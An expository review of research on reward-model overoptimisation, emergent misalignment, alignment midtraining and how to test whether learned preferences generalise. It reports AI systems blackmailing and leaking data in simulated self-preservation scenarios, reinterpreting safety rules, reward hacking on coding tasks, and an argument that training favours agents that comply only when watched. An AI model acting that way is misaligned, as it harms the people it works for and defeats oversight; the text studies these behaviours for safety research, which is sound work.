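In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard way to measure this failure. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold reward. They used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

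The gold reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern they called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and β is unrelated to the drift penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

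Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues also calculated that if quality followed a bell curve, and independent noise either did too or stayed within narrow limits, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, as in the last column of the table above. The fall they observed therefore needs another explanation, and a shortcut is one candidate.

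*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in policies trained with DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin during the first pass over the training data.

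Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence and p the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt, the gain in gold reward is at most:

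σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The term 2pM is the largest expected number of compared responses that could answer the prompt. For the medical catalogue, we count each question and contrast once, since ten wordings of a pair are far from independent. That leaves 1,000 pairs, or ten responses per question, which gives log(1 + 10) = 2.4. The divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, which reaches 2.4 at about N = 29. In this model, selecting from more than about 29 answers cannot raise the ceiling, because the pairs contain no more information about which answers are good.

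Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. The best gain in gold reward grew roughly linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 12% between 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons. A linear fit in log M was nearly as good, so the slow growth is more certain than the square-root form. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training a new one. They also used the gold reward to find the best N, which a developer with only the proxy could not do.

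Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, ask which way a policy will move when a developer changes the reward model. Their forecast for any feature, such as length or the number of headings, is:

change in the feature ≈ κ × covariance of the feature with the change in score

The covariance is between different answers to the same prompt, and κ is a constant fitted to earlier runs. A developer samples several answers from the current policy and scores them with the old and new reward models. Suppose the new model adds reward for bulleted lists, and answers with lists tend to be longer. The covariance with length is then positive, so the forecast is longer answers, even though the developer never meant to reward length.

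Wang and colleagues tested this in 54 reinforcement learning runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and fixed the forecasts beforehand. The forecasts gave a consistent direction for 20 changes in features such as headings and summaries, and all 20 were correct after 200 steps. With one fitted constant per feature, the method explained 82% of the size of the changes in the main features. These results exclude two of the eight edited reward models, because the policies trained on them wrote increasingly long answers until 48% and 30% of responses hit the length limit.

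The researchers found it harder to forecast harm, measured as the gap between proxy and gold reward. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted ranking of the edits closely matched the real one (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200 the ranking of the experimental edits had reversed, although three realistic upgrades to the reward model kept their order. A short trial run can therefore favour the wrong edit. As the policy drifts, samples from its starting point predict its behaviour less well, so the developer has to sample again.

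### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy is a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the example with one empty hedge in 10,000 answers, doubling β from 0.5 to 1 cuts the eventual share of empty hedges from 69% to 1.5%. But the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. If a much better answer scores 2 points above the rest, training multiplies its odds by 55 with the weaker penalty and by only 7 with the stronger one.

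Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Wang and colleagues found that a policy's initial response to an edited reward model did not depend on the penalty's coefficient, β, so β is unlikely to offer much protection in a short run.

Huang and colleagues suggest penalising the χ² divergence, which equals the coverage measure C minus one. If a policy moves all its probability to a set of answers that began with 1% of it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence rises to only 4.6 but the χ² divergence rises to 99, so the χ² penalty discourages large shifts towards rare answers much more strongly. Their method applies this penalty when choosing among sampled answers. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N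 grew, while the accuracy of their method levelled off. The developer still has to choose the penalty's strength, and if it is too strong, the method misses good answers.

Relabelling on-policy data aims to correct the reward model itself. The developer samples pairs of answers from the current policy, has someone judge them and retrains the reward model. Optimisation makes this efficient because more of the sampled pairs expose the reward model's error. Among 1,000 random pairs from the original policy, about 20 contain one empty hedge and one ordinary answer. The number rises to about 460 if both answers in each pair come from best-of-100 sampling.

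Every round adds labelling costs. Using a model as the judge keeps them low, but its scores may also favour empty hedges. Each corrected reward model also overrates its own set of rare answers, and Wang and colleagues cite work by Wolf and others in which overoptimisation persisted through repeated rounds.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, try to adapt the reward model without new labels. They observed that after reinforcement learning, a reward model gave similar scores to different answers to the same prompt. Their method, MetaRM, repeats four steps:

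1. Sample several answers per prompt from the current policy, and measure how far apart the reward model scores them.
2. Temporarily adjust the reward model's weights to push those scores further apart.
3. Using the adjusted weights, calculate the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on the original labelled pairs.
4. Apply that gradient to the unadjusted weights.

Training then gives more weight to original pairs that also help the reward model tell the new answers apart. GPT-4 judged the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. The policy beat its starting point on 44 of 100 harmlessness prompts after one round, then on 65, 69 and 64 after the next three. On summaries, it won on 78 in round four, its peak, and on 72 in round five. The best harmlessness policy beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on 54 prompts and lost on 15.

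These gains are encouraging, but the temporary adjustment rewards a wide gap between two answers' scores regardless of which answer scores higher. Only the original pairs determine which one should. If the medical catalogue never separates honest doubt from empty hedging, MetaRM could widen the gap in favour of the hedge. It should therefore help most where the reward model already prefers the right answer, but too weakly. Dou and colleagues did not test it on a known shortcut.

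### A good reward that never reaches other prompts

In all these cases the reward model overrates some answers, even to familiar prompts. A policy can also fail with a perfect reward. Reinforcement learning scores only answers to the training prompts, and behaviour on other prompts changes only because the same weights produce it. A policy trained on the 200 medical questions might express uncertainty on every one of them and still guess confidently about tenancy law, because training never scored an answer on that subject. The drift penalty would not prevent this, because it only discourages change, and the policy's answers about tenancy law haven't changed.

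The two faults need different repairs. To tell them apart, a developer can score the policy's tenancy answers with the reward model and ask a lawyer to check the answers. If bluffs get high scores, the reward is wrong, and training on more tenancy prompts would make the bluffing worse. If bluffs get low scores, the developer can add tenancy questions to the reinforcement learning prompts without collecting new preference pairs. DPO has no separate reward model to apply to new prompts, so the developer would normally need new pairs.

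*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the second fault. It compares five preference-training methods: PPO and GRPO, which are reinforcement learning algorithms, and DPO, KTO and ORPO, which train directly on fixed data. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. The table shows the percentage of its summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to a human-written one.

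| Training, on Reddit data only | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating good summaries) | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods trained on fixed data specialise too much in the source. The gap between Reddit and news was 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO, and KTO and ORPO also had large gaps. However, the three methods in the table did about equally well on news, and DPO's gap was larger because it scored much better on Reddit. PPO's apparent strength on news came with a loss on Reddit, which the researchers attribute partly to unstable training. DPO still raised the news score by 22 points, so some of its improvement on Reddit carried over, though much of it did not.

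Policies trained on engineering questions showed almost no gap when tested on cookery questions. But they often answered in an engineering style, and the judge did not mark them down for it. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, policies trained only on engineering questions lost 3 to 4 points.

Pseudo-labelling worked best for moving to a new domain. A stronger teacher model answers unlabelled prompts from the new domain, and its answers become the chosen responses, while the dataset's original answers become the rejected ones. This raised the news score to 78.5% with DPO and 80.2% with GRPO. Much of the benefit came from using news prompts. When the teacher answered Reddit posts instead, DPO reached only 62.9% on news. Cutting the news pairs by 90% hardly changed the result. This favours adding a few examples from each new domain to a catalogue over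 adding many more from the old one.

The drawback was that the summaries became less varied. The teacher wrote every chosen response and none of the rejected ones, so its style predicted every label. After DPO on these pairs, about 10% of the news summaries followed one template, opening with "The article discusses" and ending with what the article recommends. The teacher used this template about as often, but human writers used it in only 0.2% of their summaries. A measure of how much the policy's summaries of the same article differed in meaning fell from 0.24 with Reddit-trained DPO to below 0.1 with DPO on these pairs. The judge saw one summary at a time, so the repetition did not lower the win rate.

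## The argument that narrow examples teach a broad disposition

A policy trained on 200 medical questions may go on guessing about tenancy law. Some researchers expect better, because they think that examples of honesty about medicine can make a model more honest in general. A developer would then not need a pair for every subject and every kind of bluff. The argument has four premises:

1. A pretrained language model already represents general traits, such as honesty.
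2. Training on a few instances of a trait strengthens the trait, not a local rule about those instances.
3. The trait that training strengthens is the one the developer intended.
4. The effect reaches settings far from the training data.

All four have to hold. If only the third fails, for example, training still changes the model broadly, but in a direction nobody wanted.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that did not use preference pairs. Some used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and others used reinforcement learning in which a second model graded each answer against written criteria. None of the main experiments trained a separate reward model on preference pairs.

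### Looking for honesty inside a model

Researchers often look for a trait by comparing a model's internal states when it shows the trait with its states when it doesn't. The difference gives a direction, and adding it to the model's internal state while it writes is called activation steering. If the direction represents honesty, steering along it should make the model's answers more honest.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from the chat model Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model on risky financial advice, which lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the copy along the original model's direction raised the score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, so the direction evidently still corresponded to honesty after the harmful training.

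Besides reducing honesty, the financial data had raised the share of misaligned answers (harmful or otherwise contrary to the developers' intentions) from 0% to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Llama had already been through chat training when the researchers extracted the direction, so pretraining alone may not have produced it.

If good behaviour depends on general traits, a finished model that does well on one test of it should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues ranked 13 OpenAI models on 33 such tests and calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.107. When they shuffled the scores at random, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the tests have something in common. But the correlation is so weak that, for a typical pair of tests, a model's rank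 on one hardly helps to predict its rank on the other.

The average fell to 0.063 after the team adjusted for general ability. Even two tests of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) did not correlate strongly with each other. The models came from one company, and successive versions may improve together because they share data and methods. These results fit several partly related tendencies better than a single trait of good character.

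### Fifteen traits in twelve subjects

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to strengthen such tendencies directly, in a study that OpenAI published in June 2026. They had a language model write realistic conversations, each combining one of 15 traits with one of 12 subject areas. Truthfulness might mean correcting an unsupported claim about health, or separating measured results from assumed ones in a scientific analysis. Other traits included accepting correction and planning for what could go wrong. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good response, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model being trained for meeting them.

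The training mix was 5% these conversations and 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data. A baseline model was trained on the ordinary data alone, with the same amount of compute. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the model trained on the mix scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

The more important tests were 53 evaluations built separately from the training data, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health, among other things. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three.

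In the version closest to the medical catalogue, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The improvement was significant on 14, and the model was significantly worse on one. The table shows four of the results, where higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Evaluation outside health | Baseline | Health-only trait training |
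|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in the reasoning written before an answer | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's own goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be chance. The coding result is the hardest to explain by a local rule, because a rule about how to answer patients would not cover unit tests. In the opposite direction, a model whose 5% excluded health and science improved on health evaluations about as much as the model trained on all 12 subjects.

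The researchers tested whether the conversations or the reward mattered by keeping the conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and following instructions instead. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved results on seven. This suggests that a good catalogue of prompts achieves little unless the labels also pick out the right behaviour.

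Greater caution explains some of the gains. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and in everyday chat its refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases in which neither model refused. The trait-trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110. But seven of the 20 tested the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on those was 0.20. Good behaviour did spread beyond those traits, but the average gain on the other 13 evaluations was only 0.06, and the gains for deception in written reasoning and for scheming (covertly working against the developer) were close to zero.

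OpenAI was testing its own training method, and many of the 53 evaluations are internal, so outsiders can't repeat them. The traits and many of the tests also came from the same alignment literature. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that a deception test and a truthfulness conversation may depend on the same underlying tendency, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. That is reasonable for the second premise, but for the fourth it means that an evaluation can look very different from the training data and still be close to it, because both involve the same tendency.

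### Bad examples spread too

The idea that narrow training has broad effects comes largely from an accidental finding. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to complete programs with insecure code, and the models also became misaligned on questions unrelated to programming. Turner and others later produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on bad answers, without better answers for comparison.

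Jagadeesh and colleagues saw the same effect when they fine-tuned a model to give bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a medical test, fell by 0.35, and its scores on two general alignment tests fell by 0.36 and 0.46. A model that had first received trait training lost almost as much on HealthBench, 0.31, but only 0.08 and 0.07 on the two general tests. Here the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from long training in general rather than from the traits.

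A model trained on bad medical advice can become harmful on other subjects too. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and others argue that training finds this broad solution because it is easier for the optimiser than a narrow one. Intuitively, becoming harmful everywhere takes one change, while becoming harmful only about medicine also requires learning when to apply it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned in general, though other methods might still find a narrower solution.

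The spread is broad but uneven. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured how far the original model's internal state for each prompt was from its average state for the fine-tuning prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The relationship is probably weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each network.

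The format of the examples mattered as well as their subject. Rewriting chat-style examples, such as bad medical advice, as computer code without changing the content reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. The researchers also dispute an earlier finding that different bad datasets push a model in the same internal direction. For one model, the directions produced by medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. If this holds generally, "misalignment" covers several learned changes that tend to produce similar behaviour in chat.

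Surface features can also give a false impression of how deep a change goes. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in response length between the datasets. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and others which found that diluting the bad data, or fine-tuning afterwards on harmless data, can hide misalignment from general tests, but it remains on prompts that resemble the training data.

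For the second premise, this is good evidence that training need not produce a local rule. It is weaker evidence about the effect of good examples, because a chat model already gives mostly sound advice. One more sound answer may change it little, while a harmful answer conflicts with much of its earlier training.

### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

A broad change in disposition helps only if it is the intended one. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the training examples do not determine which broad disposition the model learns. The examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A model could prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it belongs to American culture, or for no further reason.

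The researchers wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave and why. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They generated a varied set of texts discussing each spec and trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Both copies then went through supervised fine-tuning on the same cheese examples.

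The first copy later preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had read the documents but not the cheese examples showed these values less strongly. The examples therefore strengthened a general value, but which one depended on what the model had read beforehand.

This supports the second premise but undermines any attempt to establish the third from the examples alone. Affordability and patriotism both fit every cheese example, just as different weights fitted the linear model's pairs equally well. The medical catalogue is similarly consistent with honest doubt, deference to professionals and fear of blame. Before training on the pairs, a developer can influence which of these the model learns, but has to know which rival explanations to rule out.

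Google DeepMind researchers wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they fine-tuned it on examples in which it did so. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team attributes this to the lack of counterexamples. When every example shows a situation that calls for a trait, a model can fit the data by always showing the trait. The medical catalogue carries the same risk if none of its questions has a certain answer.

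To find such patterns before training, the team had a language model scan batches of examples for repeated habits, merge the findings into a list and count each habit across a larger sample. After the researchers filtered out examples that opened by validating the user's feelings, such openings fell from 26% to 20% of the trained model's answers. The trained model's score on a test of whether it encouraged delusions stayed about the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the habit.

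### From conversations to agents

The medication-record assistant depends on the fourth premise, because it has to act on what it learned from answering questions. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested a comparable generalisation. They had a model act as an email agent in a simulated company. The model could infer from the emails that the company might replace it, and it could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. The fine-tuning examples were single questions and answers, with no tools and no hidden threat.

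The spec written for this experiment was about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions by two Alibaba models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

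Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. Adding the documents also reduced the number of conversations needed, by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5-32B and 10 to 60 for Qwen3-32B. However, with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero without the documents. The researchers warn that midtraining may therefore add little when a developer follows it with extensive reasoning training, though the test had become too easy to settle this.

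They also varied the spec. Some models trained on a version with five bare rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% when the spec divided them into more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind them. The explanations seem to have helped the model apply the rules as their writers intended, which bears on the third premise as well as the fourth.

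OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much less encouraging result in March 2026. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems face a choice and behave well. It trained a second copy on documents in which the systems behave badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

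On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the copy that read the good documents scored higher than the copy that read neither set, and the copy that read the bad ones scored lower, as expected. In chat evaluations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one that read neither. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did best. In tasks with tools, such as impossible coding problems and tests for covert rule-breaking, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

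These findings are compatible with Li, Wichers and colleagues' success because the documents served different purposes. In the Qwen experiments, they explained the conversations that followed, while in OpenAI's experiment the later training contained no examples of the intended behaviour for them to explain. The content also differed, as one set of documents described fictional scenarios and the other explained a spec. The amount of text is less likely to account for the different results, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and the Qwen experiments only 41 million. The models and later training also differed, so nobody can yet say which difference was decisive.

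Google DeepMind's work with Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to a replication on a leading company's own model. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the model on single-turn conversations, mostly requests for difficult advice, and tested it in unfamiliar settings. In one, Gemini played a therapist whose client, played by another model, had escalating delusions. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to get Gemini to violate a trait. Two other settings gave Gemini tools and a reason to break the rules.

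Fine-tuning on conversations improved all four results, some only mildly, and adding midtraining documents helped on most of them. The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from midtraining, and early versions could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Some models also became worse at using tools because the fine-tuning examples contained no tool use. This can distort tests of agents, since a model that fails to carry out a harmful command may look as if it has declined. The results are informal, but they support the Qwen finding that good conversations can improve behaviour in tasks with tools.

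### What preference pairs have taught

Google DeepMind also tried preference pairs. For each prompt, the model wrote the chosen response with the trait described in its instructions and the rejected response without that description. Ordinary DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected responses and did little to raise that of the chosen ones. Bounded DPO (BDPO), a variant that limits this, was sometimes slightly better than supervised fine-tuning but harder to keep stable. The team concluded that the pairs were not worth the trouble. Since supervised fine-tuning and preference training used very similar data, this is some evidence that broad effects can arise with or without pairs.

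*Open Character Training* relies more heavily on pairs. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. A teacher model playing the character wrote the chosen responses, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones without instructions. After DPO on these pairs, the model described itself and talked to a copy of itself in character, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 12,000 of the resulting texts. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

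To see what had changed, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, then had a judge guess its choice from the answer. They used 25,000 answers to rank about 150 traits for each model. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character. The models also became less inclined to choose opposite traits, such as arrogance, although the statements described only desired ones. They take this as a sign that a model learns the broader intent of the statements as well as their literal content.

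The DPO pairs were only partly responsible for the change in character. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual style and the trained model had to continue the conversation. A classifier scored how recognisable the character was, from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO alone and 0.86 to 0.95 after both training stages. The ranking experiment measured models that had completed both stages, so it can't show how much the pairs alone changed the character.

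It is also unclear how much of the change went beyond manner, since the writer's style again predicted every label. One of the characters was a candid assistant that tells hard truths. Training this character lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 45.9% to 42.9% for Llama and from 54.7% to 47.9% for Qwen, but raised it from 43.9% to 44.5% for Gemma. TruthfulQA depends on knowledge as well as honesty, but these results suggest that training a candid character does not necessarily make a model's answers more truthful.

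The next table sets out what kind of training each result depends on.

| Work | Training | Preference pairs | Furthest clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with written criteria | No | From health conversations to reward hacking in code |
| Betley and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code | No | Misalignment on unrelated questions |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Documents, then supervised fine-tuning | No | From conversations to a simulated email agent |
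| OpenAI's midtraining study | Documents, then reinforcement learning on other tasks | No | Multiple-choice questions close to the documents |
| Google DeepMind | Supervised fine-tuning, with or without documents | Only in a side experiment | From conversations to tasks with tools |
| *Open Character Training* | DPO, then supervised fine-tuning | Yes, in the first stage | New prompts and attempts to break character |

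The strongest evidence for distant transfer therefore comes from training without pairs. *Open Character Training* included no tasks with tools. A separate reward model adds further uncertainty, because it has to generalise before the policy can learn anything useful from it. Jagadeesh and colleagues' study, by contrast, used written criteria for each conversation, so the grader did not have to infer from pairs what counts as honest.

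### A norm learned as a price

Suppose a trained agent behaves well in every far-off setting that a developer tries. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue that this would still not show a disposition to behave well when nobody is checking. Their argument concerns training that rewards and penalises behaviour, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and runs in four steps:

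1. Such training can teach a norm only through the reward, and a reward can represent the norm only as a cost for breaking it.
2. An agent that weighs gains against costs will break the norm whenever the gain is large enough.
3. Training charges the cost only when somebody or something notices the violation.
4. If an unnoticed violation is sometimes the only way to complete a task, training favours an agent that complies only where it would be caught.

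Their example is an email agent that must not disclose private messages while negotiating a deal. Suppose closing the deal earns a reward of 10 and a detected disclosure carries a penalty of 30. If checks catch one disclosure in five, the average penalty is 6, so the agent gains on average by disclosing to close the deal. Even with perfect checks, a deal worth 40 would outweigh the penalty. An agent that can tell when nobody is checking can earn more by disclosing only then. It avoids the penalty and still collects the 10 on deals that an honest agent would lose.

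Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 had a reason to blackmail someone in a simulated company. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it had concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it had concluded it was a test. Anthropic's later models reportedly never blackmail anyone in this evaluation, but Baum and colleagues count that only as evidence of how models behave when violations would be noticed. They argue that more tests can't show how models behave when violations would go unnoticed, because any violation a test registers has been noticed.

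The argument is strongest against the fourth premise. An agent that always complies and one that complies only when watched can have identical records without being equally likely to result from training. The work on emergent misalignment suggests that training tends to find a general solution when a conditional one would need extra machinery, and the agent that always complies doesn't need to work out whether anyone is watching. Baum and colleagues accept that simplicity favours this agent. They reply that it gets less reward whenever only an unnoticed violation would complete the task, so it no longer fits the training as well as the agent that complies only when watched.

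The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often training presents such tasks. If bluffing earns a chatbot no reward, training puts little pressure on it to learn when bluffs go unnoticed. That pressure returns if the reward model scores confident answers highly and fails to detect some bluffs. Developers can reduce it by rewarding an agent for stopping and reporting that a task is impossible.

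The argument applies only partly to supervised fine-tuning, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, because imitating examples involves no penalty for violations. But its examples don't cover unobserved behaviour. The results on Qwen and Gemini therefore avoid the objection that the model learned how heavily violations are penalised, but not the objection that tests can't show how it behaves when it believes nobody is looking.

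Tests are harder for a model to recognise when their prompts come from real use. Sixteen of Jagadeesh and colleagues' 53 evaluations used data from real conversations, and the trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of them. The average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. The gain may have been smaller because part of the improvement depended on the model recognising tests, or because these evaluations were harder to improve on for other reasons.

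Baum and colleagues recommend making it impossible to violate norms that no gain should outweigh, instead of training against violations. An assistant without permission to delete a patient's record can't delete it, whatever it has learned. Bluffing is harder to block, because access controls can't distinguish a justified "yes, that's safe" from an unjustified one. Baum and colleagues concede that norms like this, which need case-by-case interpretation, may have to rest on something like a disposition, kept under human oversight.

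## How to test whether a learned preference generalises

Narrow training sometimes changes a model broadly and sometimes doesn't, so a developer who has trained a reward model on the medical catalogue needs to find out which has happened. The usual test is to train on a random 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs and measure accuracy on the other 1,000. But the catalogue contains ten wordings of each combination of question and contrast. For a typical test pair, about eight of the other nine wordings are in the training set, and the chance that none are is about one in a billion. The test therefore measures how well the reward model ranks new wordings of combinations it has already fitted. A model that had memorised the 1,000 combinations could score close to 100%.

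### Holding out groups instead of pairs

In a grouped split, the developer groups pairs by something they have in common, such as the question, and holds out whole groups for testing. The choice of grouping determines which claims about generalisation the test can support.

| Held out | Example | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Whole questions | All 50 pairs for each of 40 questions | The preference applies to new questions of the same kind |
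| A topic | Every question about medicines for children | It applies to a medical topic absent from training |
| A contrast | Every pair in which one answer bluffs | It covers a kind of fault absent from training |
| The writer | Pairs by another language model | It doesn't depend on the first writer's style |
| The setting | Decisions by an assistant that updates medication records | It applies to actions as well as answers |

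The developer can test whether a preference generalises to new questions, topics or contrasts by training a separate reward model without them and then testing it on them. The catalogue has only one writer and one setting, so testing other writers or settings requires new pairs. Testing on another public dataset, as Le and colleagues did, changes several of these factors at once.

Near-duplicate questions belong in the same group. A question about naproxen and blood-pressure tablets has almost the same answer as the ibuprofen question, so training on one and testing on the other wouldn't show whether the preference generalises. Contrasts can overlap too. An answer that corrects a false belief may also admit uncertainty, so leaving out the uncertainty contrast doesn't remove every example of it. The cleanest test of a new contrast also uses new questions. With 40 questions and ten wordings,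 that leaves 400 test pairs.

The new writer should be unrelated to both the reward model and the catalogue's first writer. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had eight language models answer 977 prompts and many reward models rank the answers. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did.

The new writer's mistakes should also be natural. For their test items on factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues took some wrong answers from models told to insert subtle errors and others from models that made mistakes unprompted. The unprompted errors were harder for reward models to detect. Most catalogues use deliberate errors, so a test built the same way will probably be too easy.

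For the setting, the test pairs can be medication reviews cut off at a decision, including some in which carrying on is right.

### Probes that separate the shortcut from the trait

A reward model can pass most of these splits with a shortcut, because new questions and topics may have the same length gap as the old ones. A probe is a set of test pairs in which the shortcut and the intended trait favour different answers. One probe for the medical catalogue could pair short honest answers with longer bluffs. Another could pair answers that express doubt in plain words with bluffs that open with "It depends". A reward model that relies entirely on the shortcut will score close to 0% on these probes, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, so even a few dozen questions can reveal it.

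The developer also needs questions to which the preference should not apply, such as 17 × 6, and should report accuracy on them separately.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets for reward models. Some pairs tested the model far from its training data, for example on American history after training on programming. Others checked for a particular mistake. In one of these, the preferred response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. In another, the test prompts explicitly asked for wrong answers.

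The reward models generalised well to the distant test sets. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge Python programming reached 84% accuracy on history questions. But it did much worse on the probes. After training on ordinary instructions, it preferred blatantly disobedient responses if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and it preferred accurate answers when the prompt asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the distant test sets but, on average, no better on the probes.

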